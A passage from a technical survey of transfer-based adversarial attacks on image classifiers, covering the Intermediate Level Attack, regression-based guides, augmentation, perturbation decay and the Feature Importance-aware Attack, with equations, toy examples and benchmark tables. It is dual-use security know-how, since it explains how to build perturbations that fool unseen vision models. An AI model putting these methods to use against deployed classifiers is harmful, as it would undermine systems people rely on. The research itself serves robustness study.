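In the layer with three units and clean activations (4, 4, 1), suppose the baseline run changed the activations by (−1, 0, +1), lowering the surrogate's true-class logit from 5 to 3. This activation change is the guide. Candidate A's score is its dot product with the guide, (−1)(−2) + 0 + (1)(1) = 3.

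| | Feature discrepancy $d$ | Inner product with guide | Length relative to guide | Cosine with guide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate A | (−2, 0, +1) | 3 | 1.58 | 0.95 |
| Candidate B | (0, −4, 0) | 0 | 2.83 | 0 |
| Candidate C | (+5, 0, 0) | −5 | 3.54 | −0.71 |

Candidate C, which makes the surrogate more confident in the right answer, had the largest distance of the three and now has the lowest score. However, the projection loss ignores changes to units that the baseline did not change. Candidate B was the strongest attack on the imagined victim, yet it scores 0 because the baseline run did not change unit 2. With a guide of (−1, −1, +1), B would score 4 and A would still score 3. The second run can only amplify the baseline's changes, so if the baseline changed the wrong units, the second run will change them further.

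### The flexible loss

Huang and colleagues also tried separating size from direction. As Huang and colleagues give it in the conference version of the paper, the flexible loss is

$$L = -\,\alpha \, \frac{\|d\|_2}{\|v\|_2} \; - \; \frac{d}{\|d\|_2} \cdot \frac{v}{\|v\|_2}$$

The first term rewards a discrepancy that is long compared with the guide. The second, the cosine of the angle between the two, rewards staying close to the guide's direction. When the weight α is 0, only the direction counts, and as α grows, the loss approaches the plain distance objective.

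Both losses use the same two quantities. Dividing $v \cdot d$ by the constant $\|v\|^2$ gives the relative length multiplied by the cosine, whereas the flexible loss adds them, with α as the weight on length. With a product, a discrepancy that points the wrong way gets a negative score however long it is. With a sum, enough length can outweigh a bad direction. The toy candidates get the following scores when the attacker maximises the sum:

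| | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 | α = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate A | **1.74** | 2.21 | 5.69 |
| Candidate B | 1.41 | **2.26** | 8.49 |
| Candidate C | 1.06 | 2.12 | **9.90** |

Each value of α selects a different candidate, and the largest selects the one that helps the classifier. A real run is less likely to end up at something like candidate C, because it moves in small steps and starts in the direction of the guide. It is still sensitive to α, though, because the extra length an attacker can gain for a given loss of cosine depends on the network and the layer. A value that works well for one surrogate may therefore work poorly for another.

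This fits what Huang and colleagues found. With ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, as the surrogate and the best settings for both losses, the flexible loss lowered the victims' accuracy by only 1.1 or 1.2 points more than the projection loss did. The best α differed from model to model, and finding it took substantial tuning. In their released code, *Intermediate Level Attack*, the default α is 5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.8 for most attacks on ImageNet. An attacker without access to the victim would have to tune α on other networks and hope that the value also works on the victim. The projection loss has no such weight to tune, which is a good reason to prefer it when the flexible loss gains only about one point.

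The flexible loss is also undefined at the clean image, where $d = 0$ and has no cosine with the guide. For that step, the code replaces the cosine with the inner product of $d$ and the normalised guide.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and four convolutional networks with clean accuracies of about 95%. The budget was 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 4 on the 0 to 255 scale. To keep the number of steps equal, Huang and colleagues compared 20 steps of a baseline attack with 10 baseline steps followed by 10 steps of the second run. The table gives each network's accuracy on the adversarial images, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The surrogate is ResNet-18, and the second run attacks the output of the third of its four stages. Huang and colleagues chose that stage with a rule that uses only the surrogate.

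| Network | I-FGSM, 20 steps | I-FGSM, then second run | MI-FGSM, 20 steps | MI-FGSM, then second run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 (surrogate) | 3.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 11.3 |
| SENet-18 | 44.4 | 27.5 | 33.8 | 30.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 45.8 | 27.7 | 35.1 | 30.4 |
| GoogLeNet | 58.6 | 35.8 | 45.1 | 37.7 |

With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, the second run after I-FGSM lowers the victims' accuracy by another 17 to 23 points. The attack becomes slightly weaker on ResNet-18 itself, as one would expect if the last I-FGSM steps were mostly exploiting quirks of that model. The second run also lowers the victims' accuracy further with the other three surrogates, and across all 12 pairs of surrogate and victim the gain over I-FGSM is 11 to 23 points.

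The gain over MI-FGSM is much smaller, between 3 and 10 points on the same 12 pairs. Most later work uses momentum as its baseline, so these numbers are more informative. They also better match the conditions of the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which retests feature-level attacks with MI-FGSM as the default update rule.

How well a baseline's images transfer doesn't predict how well they work as a guide. On all 12 pairs, MI-FGSM transfers better than I-FGSM when used alone but is the worse guide. For example, the second run lowers SENet-18's accuracy to 27.5% with an I-FGSM guide, but only to 30.6% with an MI-FGSM guide.

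The second run improved weaker baselines even more. DeepFool, which steps towards the nearest class boundary, left SENet-18 with 87.4% accuracy, and the second run cut this to 43.7%. With the Carlini-Wagner attack, accuracy fell from 85.4% to 41.7%. Part of these gains probably has little to do with hidden layers, because both attacks look for small perturbations and may leave much of the pixel budget unused, while the second run can use all of it. Even after the second run, their examples were much less effective than those that began with I-FGSM.

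A similar worry applies to I-FGSM, because each baseline step was one fifteenth of the budget and each step of the second run was one fifth. Ten baseline steps therefore can't reach the edge of the budget, while ten steps of the second run easily can. Step size alone doesn't explain the gain, though. Huang and colleagues tried steps of up to two thirds of the budget in the 20-step baselines, using 1,600 images. With I-FGSM, no larger step lowered any victim's accuracy by more than 0.3 points. With momentum, every larger step made the attack worse on the victims, by at least 7 points.

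The details of the second run seem to matter little. An earlier version of the paper, *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2018), started this run from $x'$ instead of the clean image, used the flexible loss, and followed the raw gradient instead of its sign. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate and I-FGSM as the baseline, the victims' accuracies were 27.4% (SENet-18), 27.4% (DenseNet-121) and 36.1% (GoogLeNet), all within 0.3 points of the later results. The guide and the layer probably determine most of the attack's effect, though the three differences could have cancelled each other out.

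### Results on ImageNet

The code includes a demonstration on a photograph of a polar bear, with a perturbation budget of about 8. After I-FGSM, the ResNet-18 surrogate and SqueezeNet both classified it as a Great Pyrenees, a large white dog, but DenseNet-121 and AlexNet still classified it correctly. After the second run, all three victim models classified it as a breed of dog. This is one hand-picked example, but Huang and colleagues also report that the attack improved on both I-FGSM and MI-FGSM across 50,000 ImageNet images.

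They then compared it with two attacks designed for transfer. The three-term attack of Zhou and colleagues is usually called TAP, after the paper's title, *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*. DI²-FGSM, by Xie and colleagues, is a version of I-FGSM that randomly resizes and pads the image before computing the gradient. The surrogate was Inception-v3, the budget was 0.06 (about 15 on the 0 to 255 scale), and the test used 5,000 images. Each competing attack also supplied the guide, so the comparison is between 20 steps of that attack and ten steps of it followed by the second run. The figures are again victim accuracies in per cent.

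| Victim | TAP | TAP, then second run | DI²-FGSM | DI²-FGSM, then second run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception-v4 | 21.5 | 16.3 | 50.2 | 26.7 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 26.0 | 21.7 | 54.6 | 29.3 |

The second run improved TAP by about 5 points and DI²-FGSM by about 24. TAP alone still beat the second run guided by DI²-FGSM on both victims. The Intermediate Level Attack is therefore better understood as an addition to an existing attack than as a replacement for one, and its result depends a good deal on which attack it is added to.

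Huang and colleagues report results for the layer that worked best on the victims, which a real attacker couldn't know. On CIFAR-10 with I-FGSM guides, that layer lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points more, at most, than the layer picked from the surrogate alone. The advantage could be larger on ImageNet.

The other issue is that Huang and colleagues had to reimplement TAP because Zhou and colleagues had not released their code. The conference paper reported a much larger gap on Inception-v4, with TAP at 36.3% and the second run at 15.2%. A later revision corrected an error in how the experiments normalised the images, and most of the gap disappeared. The corrected figure for TAP is close to the 22.1% that Zhou and colleagues had reported for the same surrogate and victim, with a budget of 16 and different test images, which suggests that the corrected reimplementation is about as strong as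 the original. The remaining 5-point gain is small but believable, and about a quarter of the gain in the conference paper.

### The guide as the weak point

Huang and colleagues call the baseline perturbation a hint at the best direction, the one that would fool as many different networks as possible. To test how much the hint matters, they replaced the I-FGSM guide with one built to fool all four CIFAR-10 networks at once. The second run did substantially better, especially when it attacked an early layer. A real attacker can't build this guide, because that requires access to the victim networks, but the experiment shows how much a better guide could improve the attack.

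An experiment on individual channels in the 2018 version also suggests this. Huang and colleagues attacked each of the 256 feature maps in the third stage of ResNet-18 separately and tested the images on GoogLeNet. Transfer was better for channels whose activations varied more across the dataset. They argue that these channels carry more information and are more likely to encode something that other networks also compute. The experiment doesn't rule out that attacking these channels simply causes a larger change in later layers. Either way, the channels of one layer are not equally useful for transfer, but the projection loss weights them only by how much the baseline moved them.

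Later work keeps the basic idea and tries to improve the guide. *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020) still maximises a projection but uses many discrepancies instead of one, and *ILA-DA* adds image augmentations. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* instead criticises the use of two runs, because the second inevitably drifts away from the guide in the hidden layer, which may weaken the attack. Huang and colleagues had accepted some drift in exchange for a larger perturbation in that layer.

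## Better guide directions: regression, augmentation and perturbation decay

The Intermediate Level Attack takes its guide from one copy of the image at the end of the baseline run, and the second run then drifts away from that guide. Later attacks each address one of these weaknesses. One builds the guide from every baseline step, another computes the feature discrepancy on altered copies of the image, and a third avoids the drift by using no separate guide.

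### A guide from every baseline step

A ten-step I-FGSM run produces ten adversarial examples, but the original attack uses only the last. In *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, Li, Guo and Chen use all of them. At each baseline step $t$ they record the feature discrepancy $d_t$ and the surrogate's loss $l_t$. They then look for weights $w$ that predict the loss from the discrepancy, using ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights:

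$$\min_{w} \; \sum_{t=0}^{p} \big( w \cdot d_t - l_t \big)^2 + \lambda \, \|w\|_2^2$$

Here $p$ is the number of baseline steps and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution has a closed form. If $H$ is the matrix with the discrepancies as its rows, and $r$ is the list of losses, then

$$w^* = (H^\top H + \lambda I)^{-1} H^\top r$$

The original attack maximises $v \cdot d$. The second run instead maximises $w^* \cdot d$, which is the loss that the linear fit predicts for a perturbation with discrepancy $d$.

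Computing $w^*$ this way is impractical. For the third stage of ResNet-50, the matrix to invert has 200,704 rows and columns, or about 40 billion entries. A standard identity gives the same answer from a much smaller matrix, with 11 rows and columns when the baseline takes ten steps:

$$w^* = H^\top (H H^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} r$$

In this form it is clear that the guide is always a weighted sum of the recorded discrepancies. When $\lambda$ is very large, $\lambda I$ swamps $H H^\top$, and the guide points in the direction of

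$$H^\top r = \sum_{t} l_t \, d_t$$

The sum weights each discrepancy by the loss it caused. Its overall scale doesn't matter because the attack uses only the sign of the pixel gradient. If the sum contains only the last step, it points in the same direction as the original guide.

Suppose the baseline took two steps on the three-unit layer. The first gave a discrepancy of (−1, 0, 0) and a loss of 1, and the second gave (−1, 0, +1) and a loss of 2. With strong regularisation the guide is

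$$1 \cdot (-1, 0, 0) + 2 \cdot (-1, 0, +1) = (-3, 0, +2)$$

The original attack would use (−1, 0, +1), which weights units 1 and 3 equally. The new guide gives unit 1 1.5 times the weight of unit 3, because unit 1 had already moved at the first step. With $\lambda = 1$ the solution is (−0.8, 0, +0.6), which lowers the ratio to 1.33. Candidate B, which changes only unit 2, still scores zero in every case because neither baseline step moved that unit.

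Li, Guo and Chen found that small values of $\lambda$ worked badly. On CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, the best value they tried gave an average success rate of 79.55%, and the limit of infinite $\lambda$ gave 79.38%. They used the limit from then on, so their main results come from a method that is closer to a weighted average than to a fitted regression. This is unsurprising, since a dozen data points can't determine many thousands of weights.

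The discrepancies also vary in length during a run, from near 0 to over 100 on CIFAR-100, so the later steps would dominate the sum. Li, Guo and Chen therefore divide each discrepancy by its length before summing. This raised the success rate only slightly, from 85.27% to 85.53%, with a wide ResNet as the surrogate and VGG-19 as the victim.

The number of baseline steps matters more. With a budget of 0.03 (about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale), the original attack transferred best when its guide came from about the tenth I-FGSM step, and transferred less well as the baseline ran longer. Li, Guo and Chen suggest that early results overfit less to the surrogate. They also point out that the later discrepancies are nearly identical, so they add little to a regression. In the same experiment, however, I-FGSM without a second run kept transferring better with more steps, which doesn't quite fit the overfitting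 explanation.

### Gains from the regression guide

The main ImageNet test used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ten convolutional victims and 5,000 images. The original attack and the regression version both took their guides from ten baseline steps, so the comparison isolates the effect of using the earlier steps. With a budget of 0.03, the average success rate was 25.3% for I-FGSM, 56.5% for the original attack and 60.4% for the regression guide. With a budget of 0.1, the original attack reached 94.9%, and the regression guide added 0.2 points. On CIFAR-100, with VGG-19 as the surrogate and four victims, the regression guide added 1.9 points at a budget of 0.03.

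The regression guide also beat the original attack with other baselines. On ImageNet with a budget of 0.03, the gain was 3.2 points with MI-FGSM and 1.3 points with TAP, the three-term attack of Zhou and colleagues. MI-FGSM was better than I-FGSM on its own but worse as a source of guides, as Huang and colleagues had found on CIFAR-10.

*An Intermediate-level Attack Framework on The Basis of Linear Regression* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022), a journal version, tried other ways of fitting the weights. Support vector regression minimises the size of the weights while keeping every prediction within a set tolerance. ElasticNet adds a penalty that drives many weights to exactly zero. The table gives average success rates in per cent for the same surrogate and victims, with budgets on the 0 to 255 scale.

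| Budget | I-FGSM | Original attack | Ridge | Support vector | ElasticNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 48.4 | 87.5 | 88.6 | 88.7 | 80.8 |
| 8 | 27.5 | 60.0 | 63.4 | 64.0 | 50.1 |
| 4 | 11.7 | 27.3 | 30.6 | 31.6 | 21.1 |

Most of the gain over I-FGSM comes from running a second stage at all. The regression adds about 3 points at the two smaller budgets and about 1 point at a budget of 16. ElasticNet does worse than the original attack, and increasing the penalty that zeroes the weights, which leaves most of the layer out of the guide, makes it worse still.

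Improving the source of the discrepancies helps more than improving the regression fit. Guo and colleagues ran the baseline ten times from random starting points and pooled the results, which raised the average for the support vector guide from 64.0% to 66.1% at a budget of 8. They then switched to LinBP, a baseline that skips some of the network's nonlinearities when computing gradients. Ten LinBP runs with a ridge guide reached 72.2%, compared with 52.7% for LinBP alone.

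### Testing size and direction separately

Guo and colleagues also tested whether the attack needs both parts of the inner product, the length of the discrepancy and its angle to the guide. They removed the reward for length by dividing the discrepancy by its length in both the regression and the second run, which left only the cosine. With ridge regression and a budget of 8, average success fell from 63.4% to 25.7%, slightly below plain I-FGSM, although the attack still fooled the surrogate almost every time.

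To test the effect of direction, they replaced the baseline examples with copies of the image plus random noise and ran the same regression. The resulting images moved the layer's activations further than I-FGSM did, with an average discrepancy length of about 2,078 compared with 1,921. But their success rate at a budget of 8 was only 21.3%, compared with 27.5% for I-FGSM. Adding the noise directly to the hidden layer instead of the pixels gave a success rate of 12.3%.

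So to be strong, an attack needs a discrepancy that is both long and in a good direction. This pattern is less clear at a budget of 16, where the guides from noisy images did slightly better than I-FGSM (51.1% compared with 48.4%). Even these guides contain some information about the surrogate, because the regression weights each noisy copy by its loss, and that may be enough with a larger budget.

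### Several views of the image

The guide and the discrepancy both come from one fixed copy of the image, so they may depend partly on details such as the exact position or brightness of the pixels, which another network could process differently. DI²-FGSM, an output-level attack, addresses the same problem by randomly resizing and padding the image.

The idea carries over to the projection objective. Suppose the attacker applies the same transformation $T$ to the clean image $x$, the baseline example $x'$ and the image under construction $x''$. The second run then maximises

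$$\big( F_l(T(x')) - F_l(T(x)) \big) \cdot \big( F_l(T(x'')) - F_l(T(x)) \big)$$

If $T$ varies from step to step, the attack favours changes in the layer that persist across many versions of the picture. Within each step, all three images need the same $T$ because otherwise the differences would mostly measure the transformations.

*ILA-DA*, by Yan, Cheung and Yeung, adds three forms of augmentation to the original attack. It learns which transformations to apply instead of using a hand-picked set. Gradients can't adjust a discrete choice from a list, so ILA-DA uses the Gumbel-Softmax trick, which replaces the choice with a smooth random mixture of the options.

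The second technique, the reverse adversarial update, creates a mirror image of the adversarial example:

$$x_{\text{rev}} = 2x - x'$$

If the attack raised a pixel from 100 to 116, the mirror image $x_{\text{rev}}$ has 84. If a hidden layer were linear, the difference between its activations for $x'$ and $x_{\text{rev}}$ would be twice the difference between those for $x'$ and the clean image, in the same direction. Real layers are not linear, so the mirror image adds information about how the layer responds on the other side of the clean image. The remaining technique, attack interpolation, blends adversarial examples. Any weighted average of two images within the pixel budget is also within it.

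Yan, Cheung and Yeung report an average success rate of 84.5% on nine undefended ImageNet models, 19.5% better than the original attack and 4.7% better than the previous best. If these are percentage points, the original attack averaged 65.0%. The gain over the original attack is much larger than the regression guide's 1 to 4 points, but it is unclear how much of it comes from a better guide. The 84.5% combines all three techniques, and transformations also help attacks that don't use hidden layers.

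### Drift from the guide

Neither a regression guide nor augmentation stops the second run from deviating from the guide's direction. Huang and colleagues accepted this deviation in exchange for a longer discrepancy. Li, Guo, Zuo and Chen tested whether that tradeoff is worthwhile in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*.

One experiment used two VGG-19 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a surrogate and a victim, with identical lower layers, so a given feature change at the chosen layer reached the upper layers of both networks in the same form. It measured each network's loss for feature changes with different projections onto the guide and different angles to it. Among changes with similar projections, those at larger angles to the guide caused a lower loss on the victim. The original attack's feature change reached a cosine of about 0.90 with its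 guide, and it did less damage than smaller changes that pointed exactly along the guide.

Even at a cosine of 0.90, the discrepancy is about 26 degrees away from the guide, so its perpendicular part is almost half as long as the part along the guide. In this experiment, the perpendicular part seems to have weakened the attack.

The shared lower layers make the test easier to interpret but less realistic, since a victim with its own lower layers could respond differently to the same sideways drift. Still, the experiment shows that drift can weaken an attack even when the two networks share every feature up to the attacked layer.

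### Intermediate-level perturbation decay

Li, Guo, Zuo and Chen look for an image whose discrepancy would still fool the surrogate if it were $\gamma$ times shorter. The more obvious approach, multiplying the guide by $\gamma$ and looking for an image with exactly that discrepancy, often fails because no such image exists within the pixel budget.

Write $J_l(a, y)$ for the cross-entropy loss that the surrogate's upper layers produce when layer $l$ outputs the activations $a$. Intermediate-level perturbation decay (ILPD) solves

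$$\max_{x'} \; J_l\!\left( F_l(x) + \tfrac{1}{\gamma} \big( F_l(x') - F_l(x) \big), \; y \right) \quad \text{such that} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Rearranging the terms inside the loss gives a mixture of adversarial and clean activations:

$$\tfrac{1}{\gamma} F_l(x') + \left( 1 - \tfrac{1}{\gamma} \right) F_l(x)$$

At each step, the attacker passes the current image through the surrogate's lower layers, mixes its activations with the stored clean ones, and passes the mixture through the upper layers. The attacker then backpropagates the loss to the pixels and takes an ordinary signed step. With $\gamma = 10$, the mixture is 90% clean and 10% adversarial activations. The victim processes the final $x'$ without mixing.

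The decayed discrepancy $d / \gamma$ serves as the guide. The full discrepancy $d$ points in the same direction and is $\gamma$ times longer, so it does not drift from the guide. Because this holds by construction for any image, the important question is whether the decayed discrepancy is itself adversarial, and the objective rewards that.

On the three-unit layer with clean activations (4, 4, 1), candidate A changes the activations to (2, 4, 2). With $\gamma = 2$, the upper layers receive (3, 4, 1.5), and the true-class logit is 3.5, halfway between the clean value of 5 and the unmixed value of 2. Candidate B's logit becomes 4 instead of 3. A still lowers the logit more than B because the toy logit is linear. Any benefit from decay has to come from nonlinearities, such as those in the upper layers of a real network or the softmax.

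The two extremes of $\gamma$ connect the method to earlier attacks. At $\gamma = 1$ it is I-FGSM. As $\gamma$ becomes very large, the mixture approaches the clean activations, and the objective behaves like $v \cdot d$, where the fixed $v$ is the loss gradient at the clean activations. For values in between, the method computes the gradient at a point that moves with the attack but stays closer to the clean activations.

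### Why decay might help

Li, Guo, Zuo and Chen explain the benefit through the pixel gradient. In a network built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, this gradient depends on the lower layers, on which upper units are active, and on the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. The logit gradient is $\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{y}$, the predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. I-FGSM makes the surrogate much more wrong than the victim, so their probabilities differ, and so do the directions in which their gradients would move the image next.

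They tested this on ten pairs of VGG-19 networks by replacing parts of the surrogate's gradient with the victim's. Replacing either the pattern of active units or $\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{y}$ improved transfer considerably. Replacing $\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{y}$ helped more in the early steps, and replacing the active units helped slightly more at the end. A real attacker can't make these substitutions, but decay may achieve part of the effect by making the surrogate's predictions less wrong. On the same kind of pairs, ILPD's gradients matched the victim's better than I-FGSM's did, especially after the first 20 steps. After 100 steps, ILPD's success rate was 4 points higher.

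They also argue that the original attack benefits in a similar way because its guide approximates the loss gradient at the clean activations. This is less convincing because the approximation holds only if the baseline moved the activations roughly along that gradient, which a pixel budget does not guarantee.

### Results of perturbation decay

The ImageNet experiments used a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 8. The 13 victims included a second ResNet-50, several other convolutional networks and four vision transformers. Every attack ran for 100 steps on 5,000 images. The table gives some of the success rates, in per cent. The regression attack is the journal version by Guo and colleagues.

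| Victim | I-FGSM | DI²-FGSM | Regression attack | Perturbation decay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-152 | 18.9 | 47.2 | 55.6 | 69.9 |
| Inception-v3 | 22.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 64.7 |
| VGG-19 | 45.0 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 88.1 |
| ViT-B | 4.4 | 12.8 | 13.8 | 20.4 |
| Swin-B | 5.2 | 13.9 | 16.5 | 26.9 |
| Average of 13 victims | 22.4 | 46.9 | 47.0 | 57.1 |

Perturbation decay raises the success rate by 10 points on average over the regression attack. On CIFAR-10, with VGG-19 as the surrogate, seven victims and a perturbation budget of 4, the gain is 3.9 points, from 58.9% to 62.8%. Li, Guo, Zuo and Chen compare decay with the original attack only by the victim's loss, which rose from 4.08 to 4.54 with decay. Decay's gain in success rate over the original attack is probably at least as large as its gain over the regression attack, since the regression attack had already improved on the original.

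The increase in loss came with a smaller discrepancy than the original attack's. This complicates the same four researchers' earlier finding, in the journal version of the regression attack paper, that larger discrepancies go with better transfer. The length of the discrepancy may predict transfer well among attacks that follow similar guides but poorly between attacks that choose their directions differently.

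The ILPD runs also added random noise to the image at every step, to match the random transformations in the competing feature-level attacks. This makes the comparison with the regression attack fair in that respect, but some of the gain over I-FGSM may come from the noise. DI²-FGSM, which uses no hidden layer, did about as well on average as the regression attack.

Li, Guo, Zuo and Chen tuned $\gamma$ between 2 and 10. Every value above 1 that they tried improved on no decay, so $\gamma$ doesn't need careful tuning. The best value was 10 on ImageNet, at the edge of the range, and about 3.3 on CIFAR-10. They measured these effects on the same victims as in the main results, so the reported gains may be slightly optimistic for an attacker who has to choose $\gamma$ without testing on the victims.

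The method also works well when the mixing happens at different layers. Mixing at the first layer of ResNet-50 still gave an average of 53.1%, above every competitor. That layer's output is close to the pixels, so mixing there is roughly the same as weakening the perturbation in the surrogate's input. Much of the gain may therefore come from computing gradients nearer the clean image, and less from any special property of the middle layers.

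Against four networks trained or modified to resist adversarial examples, perturbation decay had an average success rate of 24.7%, compared with 18.7% for the regression attack with the same surrogate and budget. Most of that difference came from a robust EfficientNet, where the rates were 50.0% and 34.6%. On a robust ResNet-50 and a robust transformer, decay succeeded on about 12% of images, within one percentage point of the regression attack and less than 3 points above I-FGSM.

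## Feature Importance-aware Attack: weighting features by averaged gradients

Wang and colleagues introduced the Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA) in 2021. It takes its direction from the clean image, whereas the Intermediate Level Attack and its successors take theirs from an attack on the surrogate. The attacker estimates how much each activation in one hidden layer supports the true class, then lowers the activations that support it and raises those that count against it.

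Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid the indiscriminate distortion that they blamed for the weak transfer of distance-based attacks. They assume that separately trained networks learn much the same features of objects, so a good attack would concentrate its limited pixel changes on those features. The attacker has to identify them using only one network.

### Averaging the gradient over damaged copies

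The starting point is the gradient of the true-class logit $z_y$ with respect to each activation in layer $l$. A gradient of 0.5 means that raising the activation by a small amount raises the logit by half that amount. At conv3.3 of VGG-16, a map of this gradient looks noisy, with large values far from the object. Wang and colleagues attribute the noise to the surrogate's peculiarities, and they try to remove it by computing the gradient on many damaged copies of the image:

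$$\bar{w} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left. \frac{\partial z_y}{\partial F_l} \right|_{\,x \odot M_n}$$

Here $M_n$ is a random array the same size as the image, whose entries are 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. With $p = 0.3$, the mask sets about 45,000 of the 150,528 values in each copy of a 224 by 224 image to zero. $C$ is the length of the summed vector. Wang and colleagues call $\bar{w}$ the aggregate gradient and use it as the feature importance.

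This damage changes the fine detail but leaves shapes and general texture visible. Weights that depend on the object should therefore be similar in every copy, while weights that depend on fine detail should fluctuate and largely cancel out in the sum.

The whole attack then runs as follows:

1. Make 30 copies of the clean image, each with a different random mask.
2. Pass each copy through the surrogate and backpropagate the true-class logit to layer $l$.
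3. Add the 30 gradients and divide by the length of the sum. The result $\bar{w}$ stays fixed from here on.
4. Starting from the clean image, use MI-FGSM to minimise

$$L(x') = \sum_i \bar{w}_i \, F_l(x')_i \quad \text{such that} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The second stage uses the usual ten steps of size 1.6, with a minus sign in the update because the attack minimizes its objective. The division in step 3 does not change the final image, because MI-FGSM rescales the pixel gradient and then keeps only its sign. The weights require 30 gradient computations, in addition to the ten for the attack steps.

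Wang and colleagues tested values of $p$ from 0.1 to 0.5 and between 5 and 40 copies, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. More copies helped, with diminishing returns. The best $p$ was 0.2 to 0.3 against ordinary victims but about 0.1 against adversarially trained ones, and 0.5 hurt the attack badly. Their main results therefore use 0.3 for ordinary victims and 0.1 for adversarially trained ones, although a real attacker may not know which kind of victim they are attacking.

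### A frozen estimate of the logit

Without the averaging, the objective has a simple meaning. Write $a$ for the layer's clean activations, $a'$ for the altered ones, and $w$ for the gradient at the clean image. The first-order expansion of the logit is

$$z_y(a') \approx z_y(a) + \sum_i w_i \, (a'_i - a_i)$$

Only $\sum_i w_i a'_i$ depends on the altered image, so minimising it minimises a linear estimate of the true-class logit. In the notation of the Intermediate Level Attack, the objective is $v \cdot d$ with $v = -w$.

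An output-level attack could simply lower $z_y$ itself. By the chain rule, the gradient it would follow at pixel $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial z_y}{\partial x'_j} = \sum_i \frac{\partial z_y}{\partial a'_i} \cdot \frac{\partial a'_i}{\partial x'_j}$$

Each term in this sum is the weight of an activation times the effect of the pixel on that activation. An attack on the logit recomputes both factors at every step, while the feature-level version recomputes only the pixel effects and keeps the weights at their clean-image values. The two attacks therefore take the same first step and differ only afterwards.

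So FIA modifies an attack on the true-class logit by freezing the weights and averaging them. Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2025) write out the same decomposition for the cross-entropy loss in *Transferable Dual-Domain Feature Importance Attack against AI-Generated Image Detector*. They argue for freezing the weights because recomputed weights depend more and more on the surrogate as the attack proceeds. Perturbation decay with a very large $\gamma$ also ends up with frozen weights, but it takes them from the loss and doesn't average them.

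The three-unit layer illustrates the effect of averaging. Its clean activations are (4, 4, 1) and its logit weights are (1, 0.5, −1). The logit is linear, so it equals the weighted sum, and freezing the weights changes nothing. Now suppose the upper layers are nonlinear, and the gradient for unit 2 is 0.5 on the clean image but 1.3, −0.9, 0.6, −0.8 and 0.3, with an average of 0.1, on five masked copies. Units 1 and 3 keep their weights of 1 and −1 in every copy, so averaging does not change them.

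| | Activations | Score with (1, 0.5, −1) | Score with (1, 0.1, −1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean image | (4, 4, 1) | 5 | 3.4 |
| Candidate A | (2, 4, 2) | 2 | 0.4 |
| Candidate B | (4, 0, 1) | 3 | 3.0 |
| Candidate C | (9, 4, 1) | 10 | 8.4 |

The attacker wants the lowest score, so A is best in both columns and C, which makes the surrogate more confident, is worst. Averaging widens the gap between A and B because removing unit 2 now lowers the score by only 0.4 instead of 2.

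Whether that helps depends on the victim. If the victim's logit is $h_1 - 0.5\,h_3$, which ignores unit 2, A lowers it by 2.5 and B doesn't change it. But the earlier victim gave unit 2 its largest weight, and B was much stronger against it, so averaging pushes the attacker further towards A, the wrong choice. The method relies on the guess that if a unit's weight is unstable under masking, other networks don't depend much on what that unit detects.

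### Results and ablation

The guess seems to be right often enough to improve transfer. FIA examples built on Inception-v3 fooled VGG-16 71.4% of the time, compared with 38.6% for MI-FGSM examples. For each surrogate, the table averages the success rates that Wang and colleagues report over the six ordinary victim models. PIDIM, the strongest output-level attack in their comparison, combines the random resizing of DI²-FGSM with noise applied in patches.

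| Surrogate | MI-FGSM | Representation distortion | PIDIM | FIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception-v3 | 36.7 | 43.9 | 61.5 | 74.0 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 46.6 | 57.0 | 65.1 | 73.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 64.6 | 70.2 | 85.6 | 87.3 |
| VGG-16 | 84.4 | 74.2 | 91.1 | 96.0 |

FIA beats MI-FGSM on all 24 pairs of surrogate and victim, and PIDIM on 23. It is slightly weaker than MI-FGSM on the surrogates themselves, though the gap is large on Inception-ResNet-v2 (89.2% compared with 99.3%).

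The paper's headline claim is an average improvement of 9.5% over state-of-the-art attacks on ordinary victim models, but it doesn't name the attack it compares with. Over the 24 pairs, FIA beats MI-FGSM by about 25 percentage points and PIDIM by about 7. Combining FIA with PIDIM beats PIDIM alone by about 12. The last two gaps average 9.5, which may be where the paper's number comes from. The 7-point gap is more useful for choosing between a feature-level attack and a strong output-level one.

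FIA also generally outperformed the other attacks against five adversarially trained victims, but less consistently. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, FIA succeeded 70.8% to 87.8% of the time, compared with 45.0% to 64.3% for MI-FGSM. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, FIA's success rates fell to between 23.5% and 54.9%. On the hardest victim, an Inception-ResNet-v2 trained on adversarial examples from several networks, a combined output-level attack reached 31.4%, compared with 23.5% for FIA.

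An ablation compared three objectives that differ only in how they weight the change in each activation:

$$\begin{aligned} L_1 &= \sum_i |a_i - a'_i| \\ L_2 &= \sum_i w_i \, (a_i - a'_i) \\ L_3 &= \sum_i \bar{w}_i \, (a_i - a'_i) \end{aligned}$$

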